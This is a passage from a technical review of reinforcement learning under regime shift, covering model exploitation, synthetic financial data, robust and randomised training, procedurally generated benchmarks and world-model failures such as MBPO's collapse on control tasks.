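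The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will cause a large loss; in the bakery example, the loss is 10 pence. Training makes such mistakes more likely than chance would, because it keeps the policy that scores highest in the model, and a policy whose value the model overestimates is more likely to score highest.

The theorem also applies beyond synthetic data, because T and T′ can be any two regimes. A policy trained on a perfect copy of the old regime faces the same problem in the new one. The size of the shift between regimes can matter less than whether it changes the ranking of policies. If a trader only chooses how often to bet that the asset will repeat its last move, moving from p = 0.60 to p = 0.55 leaves the ranking unchanged, while moving from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses it.

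### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also asks when a model rules out large ones. It calls two models ε-exploitable if both inequalities in the definition hold by more than ε. In such a case, the model's errors about the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so it must misjudge at least one of them by more than ε. The tight version of the simulation lemma caps the error for any single policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, setting that cap equal to ε gives the *safe horizon*:

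H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

Here δ is the model error, the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, no reversal can be larger than ε.

With a tolerance of 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for a model error of 0.01 and 101 steps for an error of 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

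The paper uses an example to prove that the formula is exact in the worst case. The example could describe an oven with two settings that earns 1 a day while it works. One setting is safe, and the other has a 1% chance each day of breaking the oven for good. The model swaps the two settings. At an effective horizon of 11 days, the safe setting is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the reversal is exactly 1.

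Most model errors do less damage than the formula allows. In two three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10, the paper found largest reversals of 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits were 8.8 and 8.5. The smaller reversal came from the less accurate model, which had an error of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the other.

The formula is also hard to use. Like the simulation lemma, it needs an error size that developers rarely know in advance, and it counts a near miss as a complete error. If an object always lands in one place and the model always predicts a place one millimetre away, δ is 1 and the safe horizon at tolerance 1 is two steps. The formula shows why long plans in a learned model are risky, but it does not establish how long a particular robot's plans can safely be.

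### Generating more data than the record contains

Thirty years of daily returns provide only about 7,500 observations for fitting a model of thousands of companies. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (Cetingoz and Lehalle, 2025) examines whether a generator can make up for this shortage of data.

Suppose an analyst fits a generator to real observations and uses its output to estimate some quantity θ, such as a strategy's average profit. In the fitted generator, the same quantity has a slightly different value, θ̃. More generated data brings the estimate closer to θ̃, not to θ. Cetingoz and Lehalle prove that if the two values are at least b apart, the probability that the estimate is within b of θ falls to zero as the generated sample grows.

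In the trading example with p = 0.6, the policy's true expected gain is 0.2 a day, and an average over 250 days has a standard error of about 0.06. If the asset repeated its last move on only 140 of those days, the estimated gain would be 0.12, and a generator fitted to the record would use p = 0.56. Averaging over a million generated days would again give a gain of about 0.12, now with a standard error of 0.001. That standard error reflects only uncertainty about the gain under the generator, and the estimate would still be about 0.08 below the true gain.

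With 250 generated days, the estimate would fall within 0.05 of the truth about 30% of the time, and with a million it almost never would. The larger sample removes random noise that would sometimes have brought the estimate close to the truth by luck, though it is not worse on average. The practical danger is that a wrong estimate looks precise. Cetingoz and Lehalle mention that statisticians who resample data have a rule of thumb of generating about as many points as the original sample contains.

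A generator with the wrong form adds its own bias. Suppose it reproduces the share of rising days correctly but draws each day independently of the last. The estimated gain from betting on repetition will then be zero, even if the analyst fits the generator to a century of records, which is less accurate than the estimate from the 250 real days.

A correct form has the opposite effect. At p = 0.6, the chance of losing on ten given days in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, and a 250-day record will probably contain no such run. Under the generator with p = 0.56, the chance is about 1 in 3,700, which is too high but more useful than an estimate of zero from the record. The improvement comes from the assumption that each day's chance of repetition is the same and independent of earlier repetitions. Cetingoz and Lehalle allow for this case, as they direct their warning at analysts who have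 no good reason to think that their generator resembles the process behind the data.

### What generators neglect in a portfolio

A generator may also be least accurate about the part of the data that matters most to the policy. Cetingoz and Lehalle show this for *long-short* portfolios, which buy some shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements largely cancel out.

Suppose two bank shares nearly always move together. Their common movement has a variance of 100, and the difference between them has a variance of 1. Standard portfolio construction sizes the position in each movement by dividing its expected gain by its variance. If the expected gains are equal, the position in the difference is 100 times as large as the position in the common movement.

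Generators usually train to make their output resemble the real data overall. The difference between the two bank shares accounts for only 1% of the total variance, so a generator can get it badly wrong with little effect on its training score. Cetingoz and Lehalle cite a theorem for the simple case of bell-curve data and a linear generator. If there are fewer sources of randomness than shares, the best such generator reproduces the largest movements exactly and omits the rest. With a single source for both bank shares, they would move exactly together, and a bet on the difference would appear to carry no risk.

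Errors in small movements also distort the portfolio more than errors in large ones. Suppose the largest movement in a market has a variance of 100, and the generator confuses it slightly with a smaller one. Assuming equal expected gains, Cetingoz and Lehalle's formula implies that this confusion shifts the portfolio 33 times as far when the smaller movement has a variance of 1 as when it has a variance of 25.

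Most modern generators are not linear, so the theorem does not settle how they behave. Cetingoz and Lehalle designed one to avoid the problem and fitted it to about 12 years of daily returns from 433 large American companies. It splits the returns into 16 movements shared across the market and a remainder for each company. They tested a simple strategy that buys the fifth of shares with the worst recent returns, and a version that also bets against the fifth with the best. The table gives the annualized *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation.

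| Data | Buying only, ranked on 5 days | Long-short, ranked on 5 days | Long-short, ranked on 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records used to fit the generator | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Held-out records | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Generated data (median) | 1.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The generated market roughly preserves the buying-only result in the records it was built from but almost eliminates the long-short profit. A policy trained there would therefore get little reward for learning the long-short strategy. But the real profit may have been partly luck. Cetingoz and Lehalle estimate that a Sharpe ratio measured over 12 years has a standard error of about 0.3, and that reducing this to 0.1 would take 120 years of data.

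### Retraining a generator on its own output

Nobody knows the true Sharpe ratio of a real strategy, so Cetingoz and Lehalle devised a test with a known answer. They treated their fitted generator as the real market and used it to produce 12 years of artificial data. They then trained a second generator of the same design on that data and checked whether it recovered the first one's properties. If a design cannot learn from its own simulated data, there is little reason to trust it with real data.

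For the long-short strategy, the results varied with the number of days used to rank the shares:

| Ranking period | True Sharpe ratio in the first generator | Median in the second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| 5 days | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 13 days | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 25 days | 0.13 | −0.25 |
| 61 days | −0.21 | −0.61 |

Cetingoz and Lehalle conclude that their design is probably unsuitable for periods longer than a month but can recover patterns over shorter ones. The results for one and five days only weakly support the claim about shorter periods. The close match at 13 days is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the first generator had already removed most of the long-short profit. A design that always pushed this profit towards zero would have matched it too.

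They present the test only as a way to reject bad generators. The first generator's rules stay fixed throughout, so the test involves no change of regime. A design could pass perfectly and still produce nothing that resembles the next regime.

### Knowledge from outside the record

The limits on generated data apply to generators that get all their information from the sample. Many synthetic environments also use other sources, which can cover conditions the developers never recorded.

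Physics is one source of information that a simulator can add to recorded data. On a level road with friction coefficient μ, a car braking from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h this is about 14 metres on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7) and 98 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). A developer whose recordings all come from dry roads can still simulate an icy one, because the formula and the friction coefficient of ice come from other people's experiments and remain valid when the weather changes.

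Written rules can work the same way. If an exchange announces a fee of 0.25 per bet from next month, the trader can subtract it in a simulator today, even though no past record includes it. An expected gain of 0.20 per bet then becomes an expected loss of 0.05.

A developer can also include a regime because it seems possible. A trader who suspects that other funds will discover the same pattern might add a regime with p = 0.4. Nothing in the record supports that number, so any benefit depends on the trader's judgement. The simulator will still be imperfect, and the policy can still exploit its errors, but the policy will have trained in conditions where its usual bet loses.

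### Planning for the worst case

A developer with several possible regimes in mind still has to decide how the policy should weigh them. One approach is the *robust Markov decision process*, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains in detail. The developer specifies an *uncertainty set* 𝒫 of transition probabilities that seem plausible and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

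max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P. The problem resembles a game in which the developer chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the regime that gives that policy the lowest expected return. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits the fuller theory to Garud Iyengar and to Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, who published it in 2005.

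If the uncertainty set contains the new regime, the worst-case return is guaranteed, but the robust policy is cautious. Suppose the trader considers p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 both possible, and the policy has no memory. Always betting on repetition or always betting on reversal could lose 0.2 a day. The robust choice is to pick the bet by coin toss or not bet at all, which earns nothing in either regime.

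Most robust models let the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately in every state, because this keeps the calculation manageable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) warns that this can make policies highly conservative. If demand at the bakery has a 10% chance of being low on each day of the week, independently of the other days, all seven days will be low about once in ten million weeks. The adversary can choose that week every time. The paper instead ties the uncertainties to a few shared factors, as when a recession reduces demand on every day at once. In its two computational examples, robust policies did better in the worst case and still performed reasonably under the original estimates.

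Memory can reduce this loss much further. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but which action is which is not known in advance. Without memory, the policy with the best worst case chooses at random every time and gets half the maximum reward. With memory, a policy can choose at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 24.9 without memory and 49.3 with it, out of a possible 49.7.

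### Training across several regimes

Domain randomisation draws new simulator settings at the start of each episode and looks for the policy with the highest average return, whereas the robust approach looks for the one with the highest worst-case return. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) works out when a policy trained this way, without any real data, will do well in reality. It measures the policy's *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between its return in the real environment and the best return possible there.

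The argument starts from a simple policy that experiments until it has learned enough about its environment and then acts on what it has learned. Suppose this policy's gap is at most C in each of M environments. The policy from domain randomisation has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C. No gap can be negative, so its gap in any single environment is at most M × C. The guarantee weakens as the developer adds environments.

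For a finite set of environments, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap grows at most roughly with the square root of the task's length. Making the task four times longer only about doubles the gap, so the loss per step shrinks. This result depends on three assumptions:

- The real environment is one of those in the simulator.
- The policy has memory, since otherwise it could not work out which environment it is in.
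- The policy can always get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. If the first mistake on ice wrecks the car, recognising the ice afterwards is no use.

When the settings vary continuously, the bound instead depends on how often the simulator draws an environment close to the real one, and it weakens as such draws become rarer.

The trading example shows both the benefit and the cost. Suppose half the training episodes use p = 0.6 and half use p = 0.4, and the policy can see whether each of the last nine moves was a repetition or a reversal. The best rule is to bet on whichever was more common. This majority vote identifies the regime correctly 73% of the time, so its expected gain is

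(0.73 − 0.27) × 0.2 ≈ +0.09

per day in either regime. It is also the robust choice among rules based on nine observations, since no other such rule does better in the worse of the two regimes.

Always betting on repetition earns 0.20 a day in the old regime. The trader earns about 0.11 a day less than that there, but makes a profit when p is 0.4. If we ignore the days just after a change, the trader earns more overall than by always betting on repetition if the second regime accounts for more than about 27% of all days.

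A policy with a longer memory identifies the regime more reliably but responds more slowly when the regime changes. The earlier 25-day vote, which earns +0.14 a day, roughly breaks even over the first 25 days after a change, while the nine-observation vote roughly breaks even over the first nine days. If the regime keeps switching, the nine-observation vote earns more when each spell lasts less than about 59 days.

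The trader must also decide how often each regime appears in training. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) treats this choice as a prior distribution over the simulator's settings. If only 10% of episodes use p = 0.4, that regime is too rare to justify betting on reversal without strong evidence, so the best rule does so only after at least eight reversals in nine observations. When p really is 0.4, that happens on 7% of days, and the policy loses about 0.17 a day.

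Finally, suppose the trader draws p from between 0.55 and 0.65. Betting on repetition is best at every value in this range, so training does not favour a policy that checks whether it is still the best bet. At p = 0.4 the trained policy loses 0.2 a day, exactly as it would without randomisation. Yet the range is a natural choice, because it is roughly the 90% confidence interval for p if 250 days of records show repetition 60% of the time. Grand-Clément describes building uncertainty sets from confidence intervals similarly. Such an interval allows for errors in measuring the old regime. A value of 0.4 lies more than six standard errors below the estimate, so a trader who wants protection against it has to add it for reasons not found in the records.

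## Controlled experiments: training on some generated environments and testing on others

Researchers can test much of this theory in simulated games, because a program can generate as many levels as they want. They train a policy on a fixed set of levels, test it on levels it has never played, and repeat the experiment with larger training sets. Plotting the training and test scores against the number of training levels shows how much variety the policy needs before it stops depending on the details of particular levels. The researchers also know exactly how the test levels differ from the training levels, whereas they rarely know how conditions in a real market or on a real road differ from those in training.

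### The generalisation gap in video games

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun for this kind of experiment. In each level, the character starts at the far left and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. The researchers trained eight policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode.

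Policies trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they trained on, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth policy, trained on about two million different levels, did best on new ones. All nine trained for 256 million steps, so those with fewer levels repeated each one more often. If every policy played about two million episodes, the one with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times.

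*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because levels vary in difficulty, so skills learned on easy levels help with hard ones.

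They also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next. In most games the policies learned to get through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The fixed order is roughly how researchers trained policies on Atari games, then the standard benchmark.

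The number of levels needed also depends on the training method. When agents were trained on 500 CoinRun levels, standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large network weights or masking random patches of the image, improved scores on new levels, and adding randomness to the agent's actions improved them more. In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels. All these results come from small networks trained from scratch, so they do not show how many environments a current system would need. Researchers still train on some environments and test on others, for example to study how diverse the training environments of language-model agents should be.

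The gap between training and test scores can mislead on its own. A policy that solves 12% of its training levels and 10% of new ones has a gap of 2 points, while one that solves 97% and 90% has a gap of 7 points and is far more useful. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games the gap was small only because both scores were poor. Even when both scores are high, they only show that the policy generalises within one regime. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a paper on a 2020 Procgen competition, likewise separates generalisation across a distribution of tasks from robustness to a change of domain.

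### Competent play towards the wrong goal

The coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that heads for the coin therefore behaves the same as one that heads for the end, both on the training levels and on every new level from the same generator. Both policies can have a generalisation gap of zero, and more levels from that generator would not distinguish them. The baker's Saturday policy and market-day policy were indistinguishable for the same reason.

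In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a policy on ordinary levels, where the coin is at the end. They then tested it with the coin in a random place, which separated the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end. The policy still jumped and avoided obstacles well, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Success rates can understate this problem, since a policy heading for the end will sometimes hit the coin on its way.

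Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. But to use this remedy, the developer has to suspect in advance that the coin's position matters, which is easy in a game with a single coin and much harder in a system with thousands of regularities that might break.

### Training on states that the task does not need

A policy can sometimes break a misleading correlation by exploring its training levels. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) show this in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using a cross-shaped world in which the agent must move from the end of one arm to the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. A policy that always takes the best route sees four situations, in which the colour always predicts the correct move. The standard algorithm PPO learned all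 four levels perfectly but failed to generalise to a white background.

If the agent instead visits every arm in every colour, it meets 16 situations, and each colour appears once with each of the four moves. Colour then no longer predicts the correct move, so the policy has to rely on the agent's position. Twelve of these situations aren't needed to solve the training versions, but practising in them helps the policy cope with the white background.

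The extra practice can make the policy's estimates of future reward less accurate. Algorithms such as DQN estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and they learn it partly from their own estimate for the next state:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

If the agent has rarely tried action a′ in state s′, its estimate Q(s′, a′) may be little better than a guess. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 0.5 too high makes the target 0.495 too high, and the error passes back to earlier states in the same way.

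Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 200 layouts of Four Rooms, a small grid of connected rooms, and tested it on 200 new ones. Adding some random moves to the training data barely changed DQN's score on the training layouts and slightly improved its score on the new ones, but the average error in its value estimates rose.

Their method, Explore-Go, keeps the variety while reducing the error. Each training episode begins with a random number of exploratory steps, which the main policy does not learn from. An ordinary episode then starts from wherever the agent ends up, so the policy learns from the results of its own actions. This improved scores on new layouts with both DQN and PPO, even though the exploratory steps used part of the training budget. A rival method that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the grid, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse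 on new layouts. This suggests that accuracy matters as well as variety, although Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate the two effects.

The new layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, so this is a within-regime test. Exploring ordinary levels more thoroughly would not have solved the CoinRun problem either, because the agent cannot move the coin away from the end of the level.

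### Changing one component at a time

Researchers can test which changes a policy can handle by altering one part of the environment and leaving the rest alone. In the grid experiment by Wibowo and colleagues, the environment changed once, at episode 250, and three algorithms kept learning afterward. The table shows how often each algorithm reached the target in the last 50 of its 400 episodes, averaged over five runs.

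| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortly before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Observations | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Dynamics | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Starting positions | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Rewards | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| Rounding of the policy's outputs | 77% | 78% | 83% |

Each algorithm performed best after at least one type of change. A developer who tested only a change in dynamics would choose DQN, which did worst after the change in starting positions. PPO could finish above its earlier average because it was still improving when the changes came. There were only five runs, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs.

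These figures measure how well the algorithms adapted, not how well the original policies performed after the shift. Wibowo and colleagues also report an "immediate impact", the change in success rate between the last episode before the shift and the first one after it. But each success rate is an average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 2 points. DQN's 2-point drop after the change in starting positions is therefore the largest the measure can show, and the true immediate loss could be far greater.

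RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark, provides better evidence about policies that cannot keep learning. Wibowo and colleagues sorted its results by component. In tasks with a simulated robot hand, the methods PIE-G and SGQN succeeded 86% and 89% of the time under training conditions. After a large change in colours, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%. After a large change in the camera's position and angle, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

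Even two changes to the same component can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 90 under training conditions, 98 after a mild change in weather and light, and 22 after a severe one. On new road layouts it scored 3. Wibowo and colleagues class all of these as changes in the starting state. (They read the scores for training conditions off published graphs, so those figures are approximate.)

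### Measuring distance from the training range

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trains on 500 CoinRun levels and tests on more difficult ones. Its world model correctly reproduced enemies that first appeared in the harder levels, while the comparison models missed them. This is a stricter test than using new levels of the same difficulty, but knowing that the test levels are harder doesn't tell us how much they differ from the training levels.

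*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer, 2026) proposes a way to measure that distance. Every training state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so with two numbers, the training states fill a square with sides of length 1. The tests draw states from larger squares with the same centre and sides of length 1 + ε. A state's distance is the ε of the smallest such square that contains it. For example, the state (1.2, 0.5) is 0.7 from the centre along its furthest axis, so its square has sides of length 1.4 and its distance is 0.4.

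The best action is also known in every state, because the designers first generate a random neural network to serve as the best policy, then reward the agent according to how closely its action matches the network's. Researchers can therefore plot a policy's exact error against its distance from the training conditions, whereas with most benchmarks they can only compare one algorithm with another.

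This design tests policies in unfamiliar states, but the best action in each state never changes. It therefore cannot represent a shift like the supermarket's arrival, which changes the best action in states at distance zero.

### Inferring the context from recent history

Ghosh and colleagues argued that a good policy should use its memory to work out which environment it is in. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested such policies in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their specifications, such as mass, width and weight distribution, were. They then trained the policies on the most typical 80% and tested them on the remaining 100 or so.

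The method, SPARC, trains two policies at once. One receives the car's specifications and compresses them into a short code z. The other produces its own code ẑ from recent observations and actions alone, and learns to match z by reducing the squared error (z − ẑ)². For instance, slow acceleration at full throttle is evidence that a car is heavy or has a weak engine. Only the second policy drives in the test, so the specifications aren't needed then.

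For each policy, the table shows the percentage of unusual cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs. RMA is an earlier method that trains the two policies one after the other.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Recent history added | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
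| SPARC | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| True specifications provided | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

Among the policies that were not given the specifications, SPARC was best or tied for best on every track. On the first two tracks, however, it led the next-best method by only one or two points, with standard errors of about one point, so that advantage is uncertain. Memory alone did not always help, as adding the recent history made results worse at Grand Valley.

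The policy given the true specifications had the fastest average laps with typical cars on all three tracks, so a developer who tested only on typical cars would probably have chosen it. With unusual cars, it completed fewer laps than any other policy on two of the tracks. Accurate specifications were of little use when they lay outside the range that the policy had trained on.

A second experiment varied the engine power and mass of a single car. The policies were trained on values from 75% to 125% of normal and tested on values from 50% to 150%. Outside the trained range, SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of cases, compared with 98.8% for the policy that used only the current observation.

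Both tests involve a regime shift, because the policies never trained with those cars or settings. The shifts are fairly mild, though, since the same program computes the physics of every car and a car's specifications stay fixed for the whole lap. The results therefore do not show how SPARC would handle a puncture halfway through a lap.

### Choosing environments that expose weaknesses

The experiments so far mostly drew training environments at random. *Automatic environment design* instead chooses them according to what the current policy still has to learn. Always choosing the hardest environment would not work, because it may be impossible to solve, like a maze with no exit.

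Michael Dennis and colleagues published a solution called PAIRED in 2020. A generator proposes an environment, two policies attempt it, and the generator receives a reward equal to the difference between their returns:

generator's reward = return of the second policy − return of the policy in training

The generator earns 0 from an impossible maze, where both policies earn 0, and from a maze so easy that both earn 0.9. If the second policy earns 0.8 and the first earns 0.2, the generator earns 0.6. It therefore learns to propose solvable mazes that the policy in training has not yet mastered.

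Prioritised level replay, which Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel published in 2021, needs no second policy. It samples levels at random and returns most often to those where the policy's reward predictions have been least accurate. A large error suggests that the policy can still learn from that level.

These methods find environments that are useful for training without identifying what makes them difficult. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, add that diagnosis for policies that search simulated homes for an object, such as a laptop. Their method, WEDGE, uses a procedural generator of homes called ProcTHOR. One round works as follows:

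1. Run the policy on a set of diagnostic episodes and record which ones succeed.
2. Give a language model measurements from 15 successes and 15 failures, such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest route. The model suggests a weakness and writes a short program to measure it. One example is the *blind-path ratio*, the share of the shortest route that the agent must cover before the object first comes into view.
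3. Calculate this measure for all the diagnostic episodes and compare the success rates in the lowest and highest thirds. Keep the measure if the difference is large enough and it adds information to the measures already kept.
4. Take the measure with the largest difference and create new episodes in the range where the policy does badly, by moving the object, changing the starting point or generating a new home.
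5. Run the policy five times in each new episode, and keep the episode if two or three of the runs succeed.
6. Continue training the policy on the episodes that remain.

The fifth step removes episodes that are too easy or too hard. If the policy succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of keeping an episode is

10p²(1 − p)³ + 10p³(1 − p)² = 10p²(1 − p)²

The chance of passing this check is about 63% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.1 or p = 0.9. For one policy, Zhang and colleagues compared training on the 668 episodes that passed the check with training on all 4,215 that matched the weakness. The success rate was 85.4% with the smaller set and 84.4% with the larger one.

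The researchers tested WEDGE on three policies. DD-PPO had been trained with reinforcement learning in ProcTHOR, and Uni-NaVid had been trained on HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, received a worked example in its prompt instead of further training. As controls, they used the same amount of either random experience or experience chosen only because the policy often failed in those situations. The table gives success rates in percent on separate test episodes.

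| Policy and test | Before | Random experience | Hard experience | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO, ProcTHOR | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |

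Training on random synthetic experience made Uni-NaVid worse, even when it was tested in the generator that produced the experience. After one round, WEDGE beat the hard-experience control in every row, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. Some of these leads could be due to chance. In Gemini's HM3D test, WEDGE led by 2.6 points, but the test had only 300 episodes, so each success rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points.

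The ProcTHOR rows are within-regime tests. HM3D homes come from outside the generator, but Uni-NaVid had already trained on HM3D, so its result there shows that the synthetic practice improved performance in a familiar setting. DD-PPO had trained only in ProcTHOR and would have been a clearer test, but Zhang and colleagues report no HM3D score for it. Gemini's worked example came from ProcTHOR, so its improvement on HM3D is evidence that the benefit carries over to another source of homes, unless the difference is chance.

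WEDGE also depends on the failures that occur in its diagnostic episodes. If no episode contains a door that sticks, the language model has no such failures to compare, and nothing leads the generator to build a sticking door.

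## Controlled experiments: control policies trained on a learned model's output

People wrote the programs that generated the games and simulated homes in the previous experiments, so the policies usually practised under the same rules as in the test. For many real systems, nobody can write such a program. Developers can instead record how the system behaves, fit a neural network to the recordings, and let the policy practise on the network's predictions.

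The usual training loop follows Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991:

1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the computer stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. A world model trains on the stored steps until it can predict the next state and the reward.
3. The world model generates short artificial sequences, called *rollouts*, that start from stored real states.
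4. The policy trains on a mixture of real and generated steps, and the loop starts again.

Training a policy on a learned model's output can greatly reduce the real experience it needs, since a robot that takes one real step can practise on hundreds of generated ones. Rollouts are short because errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the one before. In most of these experiments the "real" environment is itself a simulator, which lets researchers repeat the training many times.

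### Practice inside a learned game

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), credits David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with reviving the idea in 2018, when they showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation generated by a neural network. One of their agents had to dodge fireballs in a room from the video game Doom. The network learned the game from recordings of random play, and the agent then practised only in that simulation.

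The agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing. With almost no randomness in the network's predictions, it survived for about 2,090 time steps in the learned game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. In this large-scale case of model exploitation, training found a reversed pair of policies, whereas the exploitation theorem proves only that such a pair exists.

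To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, so that a trick relying on one error no longer worked every time. At the best setting, survival in the learned game fell to about 920 steps and survival in the real game rose to about 1,090. Adding more randomness than that reduced survival in the real game. They compared the settings by testing in the real game, which a developer may not be able to do when real tests are expensive or dangerous.

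### Synthetic data that stopped policies from learning

A world model can also do harm by making good behaviour look worthless. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traces such a failure in model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a widely used 2019 version of the training loop. MBPO adds a world model to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from real steps alone. SAC trains two networks, the policy (the *actor*) and a *critic* that estimates future reward.

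An earlier paper by the same researchers compared MBPO with SAC on two collections of simulated robot tasks. On the six tasks from OpenAI Gym, MBPO did as well as SAC or better. On seven of the fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it never improved on an untrained policy, although both collections run on the same physics engine. Adding any amount of generated data to SAC's training on those seven tasks made its performance collapse too.

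To find out why, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil limited rollouts to a single step, which ruled out accumulated error as the explanation. They then examined humanoid-stand, a task in which a simulated human body has to stand up, and found two faults in how the world model learns.

One fault is that the model can neglect the reward when the reward varies much less than the robot's state. The model predicts the reward together with the many numbers that describe the state, and training reduces the total error. Suppose that one of those numbers typically varies by 10 units and the reward by 0.1. If the error is squared, ignoring that number adds 100 to the total and ignoring the reward adds 0.01. Reducing the number's squared error by 1% then lowers the total a hundred times as much as predicting the reward perfectly. In humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even where the recorded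 rewards were much higher.

These false rewards dominated the critic's training because the model generated 95% of the steps it learned from, or about 243 in each batch of 256. If the true reward were 0.8 at every step, the correct value at γ = 0.99 would be 80. If all the generated steps had zero reward, the average reward would be 0.04, and the critic would settle near 4 and value a policy that stood up hardly more than one that fell over.

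The other fault is that the model predicts the change in state from one step to the next, s′ − s, instead of the next state, s′. Most world models do this because most quantities change little in a single step. In humanoid-stand, it made the model's predictions far more uncertain than when it predicted s′ directly. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil argue that the resulting steps were too unreliable to show the policy what a different action would have done.

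Their fix puts the reward and each part of the state on a common scale and has the model predict the next state directly. The table gives the results for the seven failing tasks.

| What the model predicts | Original scales | Common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Close to an untrained policy | Some improvement, but still poor |
| Next state | Close to an untrained policy | Better than SAC on five of seven tasks |

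The five successes were all on humanoid and four-legged robots. The repaired version also kept MBPO's good results on the six Gym tasks, with the same settings.

The two remaining tasks involve a one-legged hopping robot. The reading from one of its sensors changes abruptly when the foot touches the ground, but the model represents each prediction as a bell curve. If the sensor is equally likely to read 0 or 10, the best-fitting bell curve is centred on 5, a reading that never occurs. Removing the sensor let the repaired version match SAC at standing but not at hopping, so something else must also be wrong in the hopping task.

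The results of the repair support this explanation better than the measurements that suggested it, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran the main comparison with six random seeds per task, while some of the diagnostic plots show only one. But neither change was enough alone, and the two hopping tasks show that the two together do not account for every failure.

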